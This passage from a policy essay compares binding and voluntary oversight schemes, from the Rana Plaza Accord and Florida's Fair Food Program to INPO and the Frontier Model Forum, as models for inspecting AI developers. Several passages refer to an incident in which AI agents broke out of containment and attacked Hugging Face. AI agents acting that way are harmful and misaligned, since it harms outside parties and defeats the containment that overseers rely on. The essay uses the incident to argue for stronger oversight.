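*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* reports much greater economic harm. It estimates that the reaction to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3 percent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 percent fewer garment jobs by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. The estimate compares Bangladesh with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries built to match it before the disaster.

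Neither study isolates the Accord's effect. During the same period, the government raised the minimum wage, brands grew wary of small subcontractors, and the Alliance was also inspecting factories. Some of the missing factories may also have been too unsafe for anyone to work in. Even so, losing close to a quarter of the jobs would seriously hurt poor families.

The Accord's successors have lasted. More than 190 brands signed again in 2018, more than 175 joined a wider agreement in its first year from 2021, and 300 belonged by September 2026, according to the International Accord. But each agreement expires, and a brand can then leave. Hugo Boss declined to renew its membership of the Pakistan programme in January 2026 and said its own audits would continue. It was no longer bound by contract, but in October it agreed to return after months of public pressure from unions and the Clean Clothes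 Campaign, which pointed to blocked exits and other hazards at its suppliers (Textalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026)).

### Tomatoes in Florida

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, founded by immigrants from Mexico, Haiti and Guatemala, began organising farmworkers in south-west Florida in the early 1990s. It uncovered cases of forced labour and helped prosecutors imprison more than a dozen farm employers and supervisors. It then concluded that prosecutions alone would not end forced labour, because new operators kept replacing the old ones.

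In 2001 the Coalition turned to the companies that bought the tomatoes, asking them to pay a penny more per pound, which would go to the pickers, and to favour growers who followed a code of conduct. According to ProPublica, it organised widespread protests and threatened boycotts of fast-food chains. The Coalition therefore both pressured the companies and contracted with them, and it did much of its own brokering.

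As with Rana Plaza, ordinary audits had missed the danger. The Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025) describes how auditors visited Immokalee in 2008 and announced, at a press conference with fast-food industry officials, that they had found no slave labour. Later that day, workers whose boss locked them in a truck at night escaped through its roof. Their employment IDs showed that they had worked on some of the audited farms.

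By 2010 the Coalition had contracts with nearly a dozen large buyers, but nothing changed in the fields because the growers refused to take part. The growers relented late that year. Whole Foods had stopped buying from Pacific, a large tomato grower, after an outcry over Pacific's past ties to labour contractors who later pleaded guilty to forced labour. Pacific's Jon Esformes was the first grower to sign, and over 90 percent of the members of the Florida Tomato Growers Exchange, the growers' association, agreed to join as a group.

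### Suspension and lost sales

The Fair Food Program now rests on legally binding agreements between the Coalition and 14 buyers. Each buyer pays the premium, gives preference to growers in good standing, and stops buying from growers the programme suspends. Growers join to keep those customers. The council, a separate monitoring organisation, audits the farms and decides whether they comply.

Its auditors interview at least half the workers present, check payroll records, and visit fields and housing with and without notice. Workers can call a hotline at any hour, and the code forbids growers from punishing them for calling. Current and former farmworkers teach workers about their rights in sessions, and the farm pays workers their hourly rate to attend.

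The council usually gives growers several chances to correct a violation, but not for some offences. For example, a farm must fire a supervisor who commits sexual harassment with physical contact, or it risks suspension. A suspended grower can return only after a new audit.

The council suspended growers six times in its first three seasons and only twice in the ten seasons since, and it has never suspended the same grower twice. It put growers on probation 29 times, all before the 2018–19 season. The council says the mere possibility of lost sales is now enough to make growers comply. That is plausible, but a more lenient council or the departure of growers who disliked the rules could also explain the record. The number of growers hosting its training sessions fell from 30 in 2013–14 to 15 in 2017–18.

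On the council's scale of 0 to 100, growers average 54 when they join, 83 after two years and over 90 from the sixth year. Buyers have paid more than $50 million in premiums, and workers have recovered about $639,000 in wages through complaints. The council runs the programme it describes, and its scores don't compare participating farms with similar farms outside the programme. Growers who stay for ten years are also likely to be the more willing ones.

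The council resolved 73 percent of complaints within two weeks in 2013–14, but only 44 percent in 2023–24. The programme grew quickly in the 2023–24 season because the US Department of Agriculture offered subsidies to farms that joined. Paying growers to join has expanded the programme faster than recruiting buyers one at a time.

### The buyers who still refuse

Wendy's, Kroger and Publix have stayed out of the agreement. McDonald's, Burger King, Subway and the owner of Taco Bell all joined, while Wendy's moved its winter tomato buying from Florida to Mexico in 2015, according to The Nation's *Farmworker Campaign Heads to Wendy’s Headquarters*. The National Farm Worker Ministry still asks people not to eat at Wendy's, in *Wendy’s Boycott*. Buyers can avoid a regional agreement by buying elsewhere, even if it works well for the farms it covers.

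According to the Coalition of Immokalee Workers' *Fair Food holdouts Kroger, Publix linked to alleged labor trafficking operation* (2026), Kroger and Publix, two of the largest American grocery chains, have refused for more than a decade to join the Fair Food Program and say that their own codes for suppliers are enough. In May 2026 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, asked both chains about alleged abuse at a farm reported to supply them, and neither replied. Years of campaigning have evidently not put enough pressure on them to join.

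### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The Rana Plaza collapse made it very hard for a clothing brand to refuse a safety agreement in May 2013. The Hugging Face attack frightened people but killed nobody, and nearly four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and its agreements with assessors. The Florida case suggests a catastrophe isn't essential. The Coalition could point to a steady stream of documented crimes rather than a single disaster, but it needed nine years. Campaigners who want an AI agreement without waiting for deaths would do well to keep a public, checkable record of incidents.

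OpenAI and Anthropic have consumer brands to protect, as garment companies do. Universities may be a better target for a campaign than individual subscribers, because they buy AI services for whole campuses and students already know how to pressure them. Kroger and Publix are also well-known brands, but they have resisted binding agreements by pointing to their own rules. Every large American developer has a safety framework it could use the same way.

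The AI evaluators' open letter of September 2026 lists conditions for access and publication but no contract partner, penalty or arbitrator, so it is only part of a draft agreement. Lawyers could write the missing clauses now, while the companies are still negotiating pilots, and have them ready for the next incident.

A joint agreement should be easier to arrange among five or six frontier developers than among 40 brands, though one refusal would matter more. As the 2012 memorandum suggests, the contract could take effect only when, say, four developers have signed, so that none of them has to worry about a rival's refusal. An agreement that covers only inspection should also cause less antitrust trouble than one that limits the pace of development, although competitors would still need legal advice before drafting it together.

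A similar agreement would be harder in AI because developers would be agreeing to inspections of themselves, whereas the garment brands agreed to inspections of other people's buildings, with dues capped at $2.5 million per brand over five years. A report on a cracked column also reveals few secrets, but an unredacted report on a training run might help a competitor, so a six-week deadline for full publication would probably be too much to ask.

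### Who could take a developer to arbitration

A promise to the public is hard to enforce because no particular person has a contractual right to it. IndustriALL and UNI could enforce the garment agreement because they were parties to it. An AI agreement needs a similar party that has money for lawyers, has a claim to speak for the people at risk, and doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

METR fails the last test because it would have to sue a company whose offices it works in. Under the Accord, the inspector reported and the unions sued, so the inspector could keep a working relationship with the factories. METR could do the inspector's job if another party held the contract and could sue to enforce it.

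AI companies' staff have no union comparable to IndustriALL, and when OpenAI's staff acted together in November 2023, they did so to bring back the chief executive. Existing unions represent many people whose work AI will change, but their members might care more about jobs than about AI agents breaking into networks. Encode or the Midas Project could sue without fear of losing access, but OpenAI has already treated its critics as a rival's allies and would resist signing a contract with either group.

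The most promising partner may be a new foundation whose board members come from several of these groups. A separate committee could give developers equal seats under a neutral chair, as in Bangladesh. Developers could pay into a fund for the foundation's legal costs under a fixed formula, so that it wouldn't depend on free lawyers. The foundation would have less public authority than California's attorney general, who already holds a contract with OpenAI, but its agreement could cover every developer that signed.

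Arbitration may suit developers, who would prefer a confidential hearing to a public lawsuit. It would also provide a neutral reader of disputed redactions, which the 2026 evaluation agreements lack. It would have to be faster, since a model can be obsolete in 15 months. A contract could copy the Accord's 21-day deadline for a first decision and make that decision binding until the arbitrators rule.

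### What would take the place of a cancelled order

A contract that provides for an arbitrator is stronger than the White House accord, which has no penalty. The Fair Food Program adds a penalty that doesn't require a lawsuit, because 14 buyers promised in advance to stop buying from any farm the council suspends. A farm that refuses to comply can therefore predict which sales it will lose, so p, the chance of punishment, is close to 1 for those sales.

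In AI, large customers such as banks, universities, hospitals and government departments would play the role of the restaurant chains. They could sign with the foundation first and ask developers to accept inspection as a condition of new business. The Coalition won over buyers before growers, and customers may be easier to persuade than developers because nobody would be inspecting them.

Suppose customers who provide 10 percent of a developer's $20 billion annual revenue agreed to suspend purchases for three months after a serious breach. A breach would then cost the developer $500 million, close to the $600 million maximum fine it could face under the EU's AI Act. The customers would suffer too, because they couldn't replace an AI model as quickly as a supermarket can find other tomatoes. A hospital that has built its records system on Claude can't replace it in a week, and only a few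 companies sell anything as capable.

A milder rule would be more credible. Signatories could keep their existing services and refuse only new contracts and new models from a suspended developer until it passed another inspection. Cloud companies that resell the models could make the developer's loss much larger by joining, but several of them own shares in developers, so they have less reason than a restaurant chain to do so.

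Suspension also works poorly for models that no customer has bought, such as the main one in the Hugging Face attack. A contract could deal with this by treating refusal of access as a breach, so that a developer that kept inspectors away from an unreleased model would lose sales of its released models.

Some customers would press developers to drop limits, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for keeping its own. Developers could also set up their own inspection scheme, as Gap and Walmart did. Customers should therefore decide in advance what such a scheme must include for them to accept it as a substitute. The minimum should be a public report and an outside body able to sue.

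## Go-betweens without power to compel

A garment union could take a brand to arbitration, and a suspended tomato grower lost customers. Most organisations that ask a company to open its files cannot take it to arbitration or make it lose customers. They rely on the company's trust, on its wish to belong to a respected group, or on doing something useful for it. Four older bodies worked this way, in social media research, internet privacy, medicines and nuclear power. The two in medicines and nuclear power had lasting effects on their industries, while the other two struggled to get the information they needed.

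### Social Science One

In April 2018, Facebook faced public anger over Cambridge Analytica and foreign interference in elections. According to The Harvard Crimson, the company approached Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, who said its first idea could not work because he was an independent academic. King then founded Social Science One with Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford.

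They were trying to end a standoff. A company's consultants can see everything but need permission to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but see very little. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, proposed giving the two rights to different people:

1. A small group of senior academics signs confidentiality agreements, sees whatever it needs inside the company, and gives up the right to publish from it.
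2. This group works out which questions the data could answer and invites proposals.
3. Independent researchers apply, other academics review the proposals, and the senior group makes the final choice.
4. The company gives the chosen researchers data and has no say over what they publish.

The senior academics also had a duty to tell the public, without asking Facebook, if the company broke the agreement. Eight foundations with different politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, pooled money to pay for the research. Facebook helped choose the two chairs and the general subject, and it could block projects that would expose trade secrets or affect a lawsuit. King and Persily argued that no company would take part on looser terms, which is probably true.

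Facebook gained an answer to the charge that it was hiding its effect on elections, and researchers were promised data. The chairs expected to have the data ready in about two months, but it took twenty. Within weeks of the announcement, the privacy group EPIC asked American and European regulators to stop the project. Facebook's lawyers worried that European privacy law and the company's settlement with the FTC forbade it to share data about individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed with the lawyers in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, but conceded that they had not paid the FTC's 2019 fine themselves.

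In August 2019 the foundations noted that the 83 scholars they were funding had only part of the promised data, and recommended winding down the project if Facebook did not deliver the rest by 30 September. Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, promised that the council, which handled the grants, would pay the scholars in full whatever happened, so they would not lose their funding if Facebook failed to deliver.

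Facebook missed the deadline. It had released a smaller dataset of about 32 million links, which counted only how often people had shared each one publicly. The Hewlett Foundation (2019) announced that the funders would not extend their support. In December the two chairs and their eight European advisers published a protest calling the situation "untenable". The full dataset arrived two months later, with more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links. Nayak (2020) reported in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media’s impact* that it went to 60 researchers at 30 universities.

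The protest may have helped, but Facebook's engineers had been building the system for more than a year. They had added random noise to the figures so that nobody could work out what any one person had read. The noise also made some studies of small groups impossible. King and Persily still credited Facebook with keeping its promise not to choose the researchers or review their findings.

### The missing half of America

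In September 2021 Facebook told researchers that its American figures left out every user whose political leaning it could not detect. An addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) put the omission at roughly half of Facebook's American users, while *Testimony of Professor Nathaniel Persily* (2022) put it at about a third of the US population. Both estimates can be right, since many Americans don't use Facebook.

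Persily credited Facebook's data scientists with finding the mistake in the data, but ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher who had been one of the project's European advisers. Facebook corrected the data within a month, but some researchers had already published papers based on it.

Allen and colleagues first found that the dataset exaggerated fake news's share of clicks on Facebook by up to four times, because it included only widely shared links. When they repeated the study with the missing users restored, the exaggeration fell to three times. Omitting those users had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests carelessness more than concealment.

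The senior academics were supposed to vouch for the data, yet the error remained for 19 months. Full access does little good unless someone has the time and the duty to check the data. In their December 2019 protest, the advisers had asked for independent auditors to verify platforms' data, but nobody had appointed any.

AI evaluators could still use the two-part design. One or two people with full access and no right to publish could confirm that OpenAI had given Apollo or Transluce complete records. These people would need to count the records themselves, as METR and Redwood did with the Hugging Face transcripts.

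Persily, who had by then resigned as co-chair of Social Science One, told a Senate subcommittee that without a law pushing them to share data, companies "will always perceive the costs of granting access as exceeding the benefits". Social Science One still handles applications for the dataset, but Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* shows that the data stop at October 2022.

The European Union has since passed such a law. According to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025), the largest platforms must meet data requests from researchers whom national authorities have vetted. Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Deliver*, welcomed the end of access that depended on a platform's goodwill. Claes de Vreese, one of those colleagues, had chaired Social Science One's European advisers. But *Research Opportunities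 and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that significant barriers remained in practice, so researchers with a legal right to data may still need people who can negotiate its use.

### The Global Network Initiative

In 2006 human rights groups had good reason to distrust internet companies, because Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data that led to the journalist Shi Tao's arrest and conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. Companies, human rights groups, investors and academics spent months negotiating a response, and in 2008 they founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI). It was meant to work out how companies should handle government pressure, according to Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the first companies to join, and company dues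 pay for much of its work.

The companies got expert advice and some cover when a government demanded data. Human rights groups got a private hearing and a quicker response when one of their contacts was in danger. GNI also assesses its members:

1. The company hires an assessor from a list that GNI has approved.
2. The assessor examines the company's policies and a sample of real cases in which a government asked it for data or told it to remove something.
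3. The report goes to GNI's board, on which all four kinds of member have seats.
4. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles and is improving over time.
5. GNI publishes a summary.

Good faith and improvement are easy standards to meet, and the worst penalty is losing membership. In 2018 and 2019 the board assessed eleven companies and passed all of them. The members may deserve to pass, since companies that care about privacy are more likely to join, but outsiders can learn little from an unbroken run of passes.

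The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had helped found GNI, left in October 2013. Edward Snowden had recently leaked documents about US National Security Agency surveillance, and it had become clear that companies were receiving secret government orders they could not discuss. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) said it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies had told GNI about their security. It added that audits, "no matter how independent", would not uncover weaknesses that a government had secretly created.

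EFF objected that the law stopped the companies from being honest with the people vouching for them. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and it credited GNI with helping to make them more careful and more open. Three months later, GNI's board passed Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in their assessments, and its public report acknowledged that secrecy laws and legal privilege had limited what the assessors could see.

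An evaluator inside an AI company could face the same difficulty. OpenAI has an agreement with the Pentagon, and some of the work under it may be classified. A contract between OpenAI and an evaluator such as METR could not override a secrecy law. The evaluator could at least ask the company to agree in advance that the evaluator will disclose in every report, as far as the law allows, whether legal secrecy has restricted the assessment.

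EFF's departure did the companies little harm, because the other human rights groups stayed. New York University's business and human rights centre also resigned, in 2016 (Labowitz and Posner, 2016, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*). GNI carried on, and seven telecoms companies joined it in 2017. But EFF had published its reasons for leaving, so readers of GNI's next report knew what to look for.

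### The Medicines Patent Pool

Pharmaceutical companies have signed contracts with the Medicines Patent Pool that let other companies undercut their prices. Unitaid, a global health agency hosted by the World Health Organization, set up the pool in 2010 and has supplied most of its funding.

A company that owns a patent on an HIV drug gives the pool a licence covering a list of countries. The pool then grants sublicences to generic manufacturers, which make the drug and compete to sell it in those countries. The patent owner may collect a small royalty or none. The manufacturers must meet international quality standards. The pool publishes the licences in full, so campaigners can read the terms.

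A drug company loses little by signing, because it earns most of its money in rich countries and the licence forbids manufacturers to sell there in breach of its patents. It also negotiates once instead of separately with every manufacturer. If it refuses, world trade rules still let a government authorise generic copies without its consent by issuing a compulsory licence. Brazil did this in 2007 with Merck's HIV drug efavirenz. The pool has never had to threaten to seek a compulsory licence, because drug companies know that governments can issue one.

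The US National Institutes of Health granted the Medicines Patent Pool its first licence in 2010, and the drug company Gilead followed in 2011. The most important licence probably came in 2014 from ViiV Healthcare, for dolutegravir, which is now part of the standard HIV treatment in poorer countries. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for those countries, could buy a year's supply of a three-drug pill containing dolutegravir for less than $45. The economist Lucy Xiaolu Wang compared drugs and countries inside and outside the pool, and estimated that the pool raised the generic share of purchases by about seven percentage points. That is a good result for an organisation that cannot make anyone sign, although large buyers and competing manufacturers also pushed prices down.

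### The countries left out

Drug companies sign licences with the Medicines Patent Pool partly because they can leave out countries where they still expect to make money. When Pfizer licensed its Covid-19 pill to the pool in 2021, the agreement covered 95 countries with about 53 percent of the world's population. It left out China, Brazil, Argentina and most of the rest of Latin America. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected that people in those countries would have to wait or pay more.

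The critics also worry that a company that has signed a respectable agreement for the poorest countries is harder for campaigners to shame over the others. The pool's defenders reply that excluded countries keep all their legal rights, and some have used them. Colombia, for example, issued a compulsory licence for dolutegravir in 2024. ViiV also agreed in 2020 to a further licence for four upper-middle-income countries, including Malaysia and Kazakhstan. The defenders have the better case as long as the pool keeps publishing its country lists, because campaigners can see which countries each agreement leaves out.

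Transluce accepted a similar exclusion when it agreed not to publish results about OpenAI's unreleased models. An evaluator that accepts such a limit should disclose that limit as plainly as the pool publishes its country lists.

The pool can't make a company license through it. Johnson & Johnson declined in 2011 to license its HIV drugs to the pool. In 2024 Gilead licensed lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, directly to six generic manufacturers for 120 countries. Gilead had the contacts and lawyers to do this itself. The pool is most useful to a company that lacks them, or that wants a respected third party to vouch for its terms.

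### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted, threatened the future of every American nuclear plant. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December, the companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund, to help plants exceed the government's minimum requirements.

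INPO sends experienced operators to examine each plant, about once every 17 months when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied it. It keeps the reports private and gives each plant a confidential rating. The companies' chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credited INPO's success to the chief executives' involvement and to these critical but private reviews.

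According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over the companies that run nuclear plants. It relies on peer pressure, backed by penalties that others can impose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a plant or close it. The newsletter writer Jack Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. He adds that a federal law makes all the plants share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them, so each company has a financial reason to care how the others behave.

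INPO had identified the problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, and criticised it for years without much effect, but the leaders of the company that owned it changed only after the NRC shut it down. The NRC closed the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its management, and in early 1988 the company's chief executive and president both announced that they were leaving.

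American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by 2010, according to Claims Journal. Running time doesn't measure safety directly, but a plant that keeps breaking down usually has other problems. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC's rules also became stricter and better-run companies bought weak plants. INPO's reviews also missed damage at Davis-Besse in Ohio, as did the NRC. Workers there found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor.

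### What the public lost

The NRC's inspectors may read INPO's reports at the plants, but they may not take them away or base enforcement on them. This arrangement makes operators more willing to talk to INPO. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's reviews in place of its own inspections, though the agency had cut back one kind of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work.

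GAO found that over two years the NRC dropped about 12 public notices of safety problems because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC published about 90 such notices a year. One of the dropped notices would have covered incorrectly set relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. The plants still got the information, but the public didn't. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

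Twelve notices out of about 180 is a small loss, and the NRC still published the plants' own incident reports. But the loss happened because the regulator's staff were avoiding duplicated work, not because anyone had decided to keep information from the public. Staff at a government AI institute with a good private channel to developers could easily do the same.

### Penalties, usefulness and leaving

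The four bodies differed most in what stood behind them.

| Body | Penalty that somebody else held | What it could offer a company | Who could leave or protest publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | None for refusing to share; privacy regulators could punish sharing | Research that Facebook could not censor | Funders left; the chairs protested |
| Global Network Initiative | A distant prospect of regulation | Advice and the approval of human rights groups | EFF and others left |
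| Medicines Patent Pool | Compulsory licences | One agreement covering many manufacturers | Campaigners, who could read the licences |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Shutdown by the regulator; loss of insurance | Frank advice from people who run reactors | Hardly anyone, since the reviews are private |

Social Science One had the weakest position. In terms of the rule, the FTC's fine raised c, what Facebook stood to lose by agreeing, while p × L, its expected loss from refusing, was only embarrassment. The pool and INPO could stay on friendly terms with companies because a government could pressure the companies for them.

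A company keeps talking to an intermediary after a scandal fades if the intermediary provides a useful service that the company can't easily get elsewhere. Gilead could arrange its own licences, whereas consultants hired by a nuclear company would not know how every other plant in the country had handled the same fault. An AI evaluator offers credibility, which a developer badly needs after an incident but may care little about a year later.

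Public departures work best as warnings. The funders' ultimatum embarrassed Facebook into releasing something, but it did not produce the promised data on time. EFF's resignation had no identifiable effect on any company's behaviour. Both gave outsiders reason to doubt that all was well. METR's earlier pilot let companies withdraw silently, so outsiders would have had no such warning if one did.

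INPO didn't need public exits because its other sources of pressure were so strong. An intermediary without a regulator behind it can't expect similar results from copying INPO's secrecy. Four cases are too few to prove this, and a reactor valve is easier to judge than a social network's effect on an election, but none of the cases contradicts this.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have an industry body a little like INPO, the Frontier Model Forum, which its members fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the Forum has published guidance on safety frameworks and helped direct more than $10 million to research, including a test of AI models' knowledge of virology.

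In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, 2025). It covers vulnerabilities, threats such as new methods of attack, and worrying capabilities, including a model's ability to help make biological weapons or act on its own. A developer that hears how a rival's safeguards failed can fix its own before anyone exploits them. Sharing this information may be the most useful thing the Forum does. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began a similar programme after the Three Mile Island accident.

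The Forum does not inspect its members, rate them or report on them to the public. Members that break their safety promises do not lose their insurance, and no American regulator can close a developer as the NRC closed Peach Bottom. A developer can also stay outside the Forum without losing customers. The Forum can help companies that want to be careful, but it has no way to compel one that doesn't.

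The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that sharing information among companies and reporting incidents are separate tools, and that confusing them would make both work badly. The nuclear industry's experience supports this view, since plants shared information with INPO in confidence but were also legally required to report incidents to the NRC. A developer that offers the Forum's private channel as a reason to avoid public reporting is asking for the confidentiality of the nuclear system without its mandatory reporting.

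Peer review would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. In 1979 most American electricity companies had their own territories, so a company in Georgia lost nothing by sending an engineer to help a plant in Ohio. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff, and neither would want the other's engineers reading its training code. The Forum could reduce this problem by employing its own reviewers and keeping them away from training methods.

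Containment would be a sensible place to start, because a company can explain how it keeps its agents inside a test environment without revealing much about how it trains them, and because a failure at one company damages the others. After agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic as well. Reviewers could rate each member's test environments once a year and give the ratings to its chief executive and to the board committee that the White House accord requires. The law would still have to require public incident reports, and the agency that receives them should publish its own warnings even when the Forum has already warned the companies.
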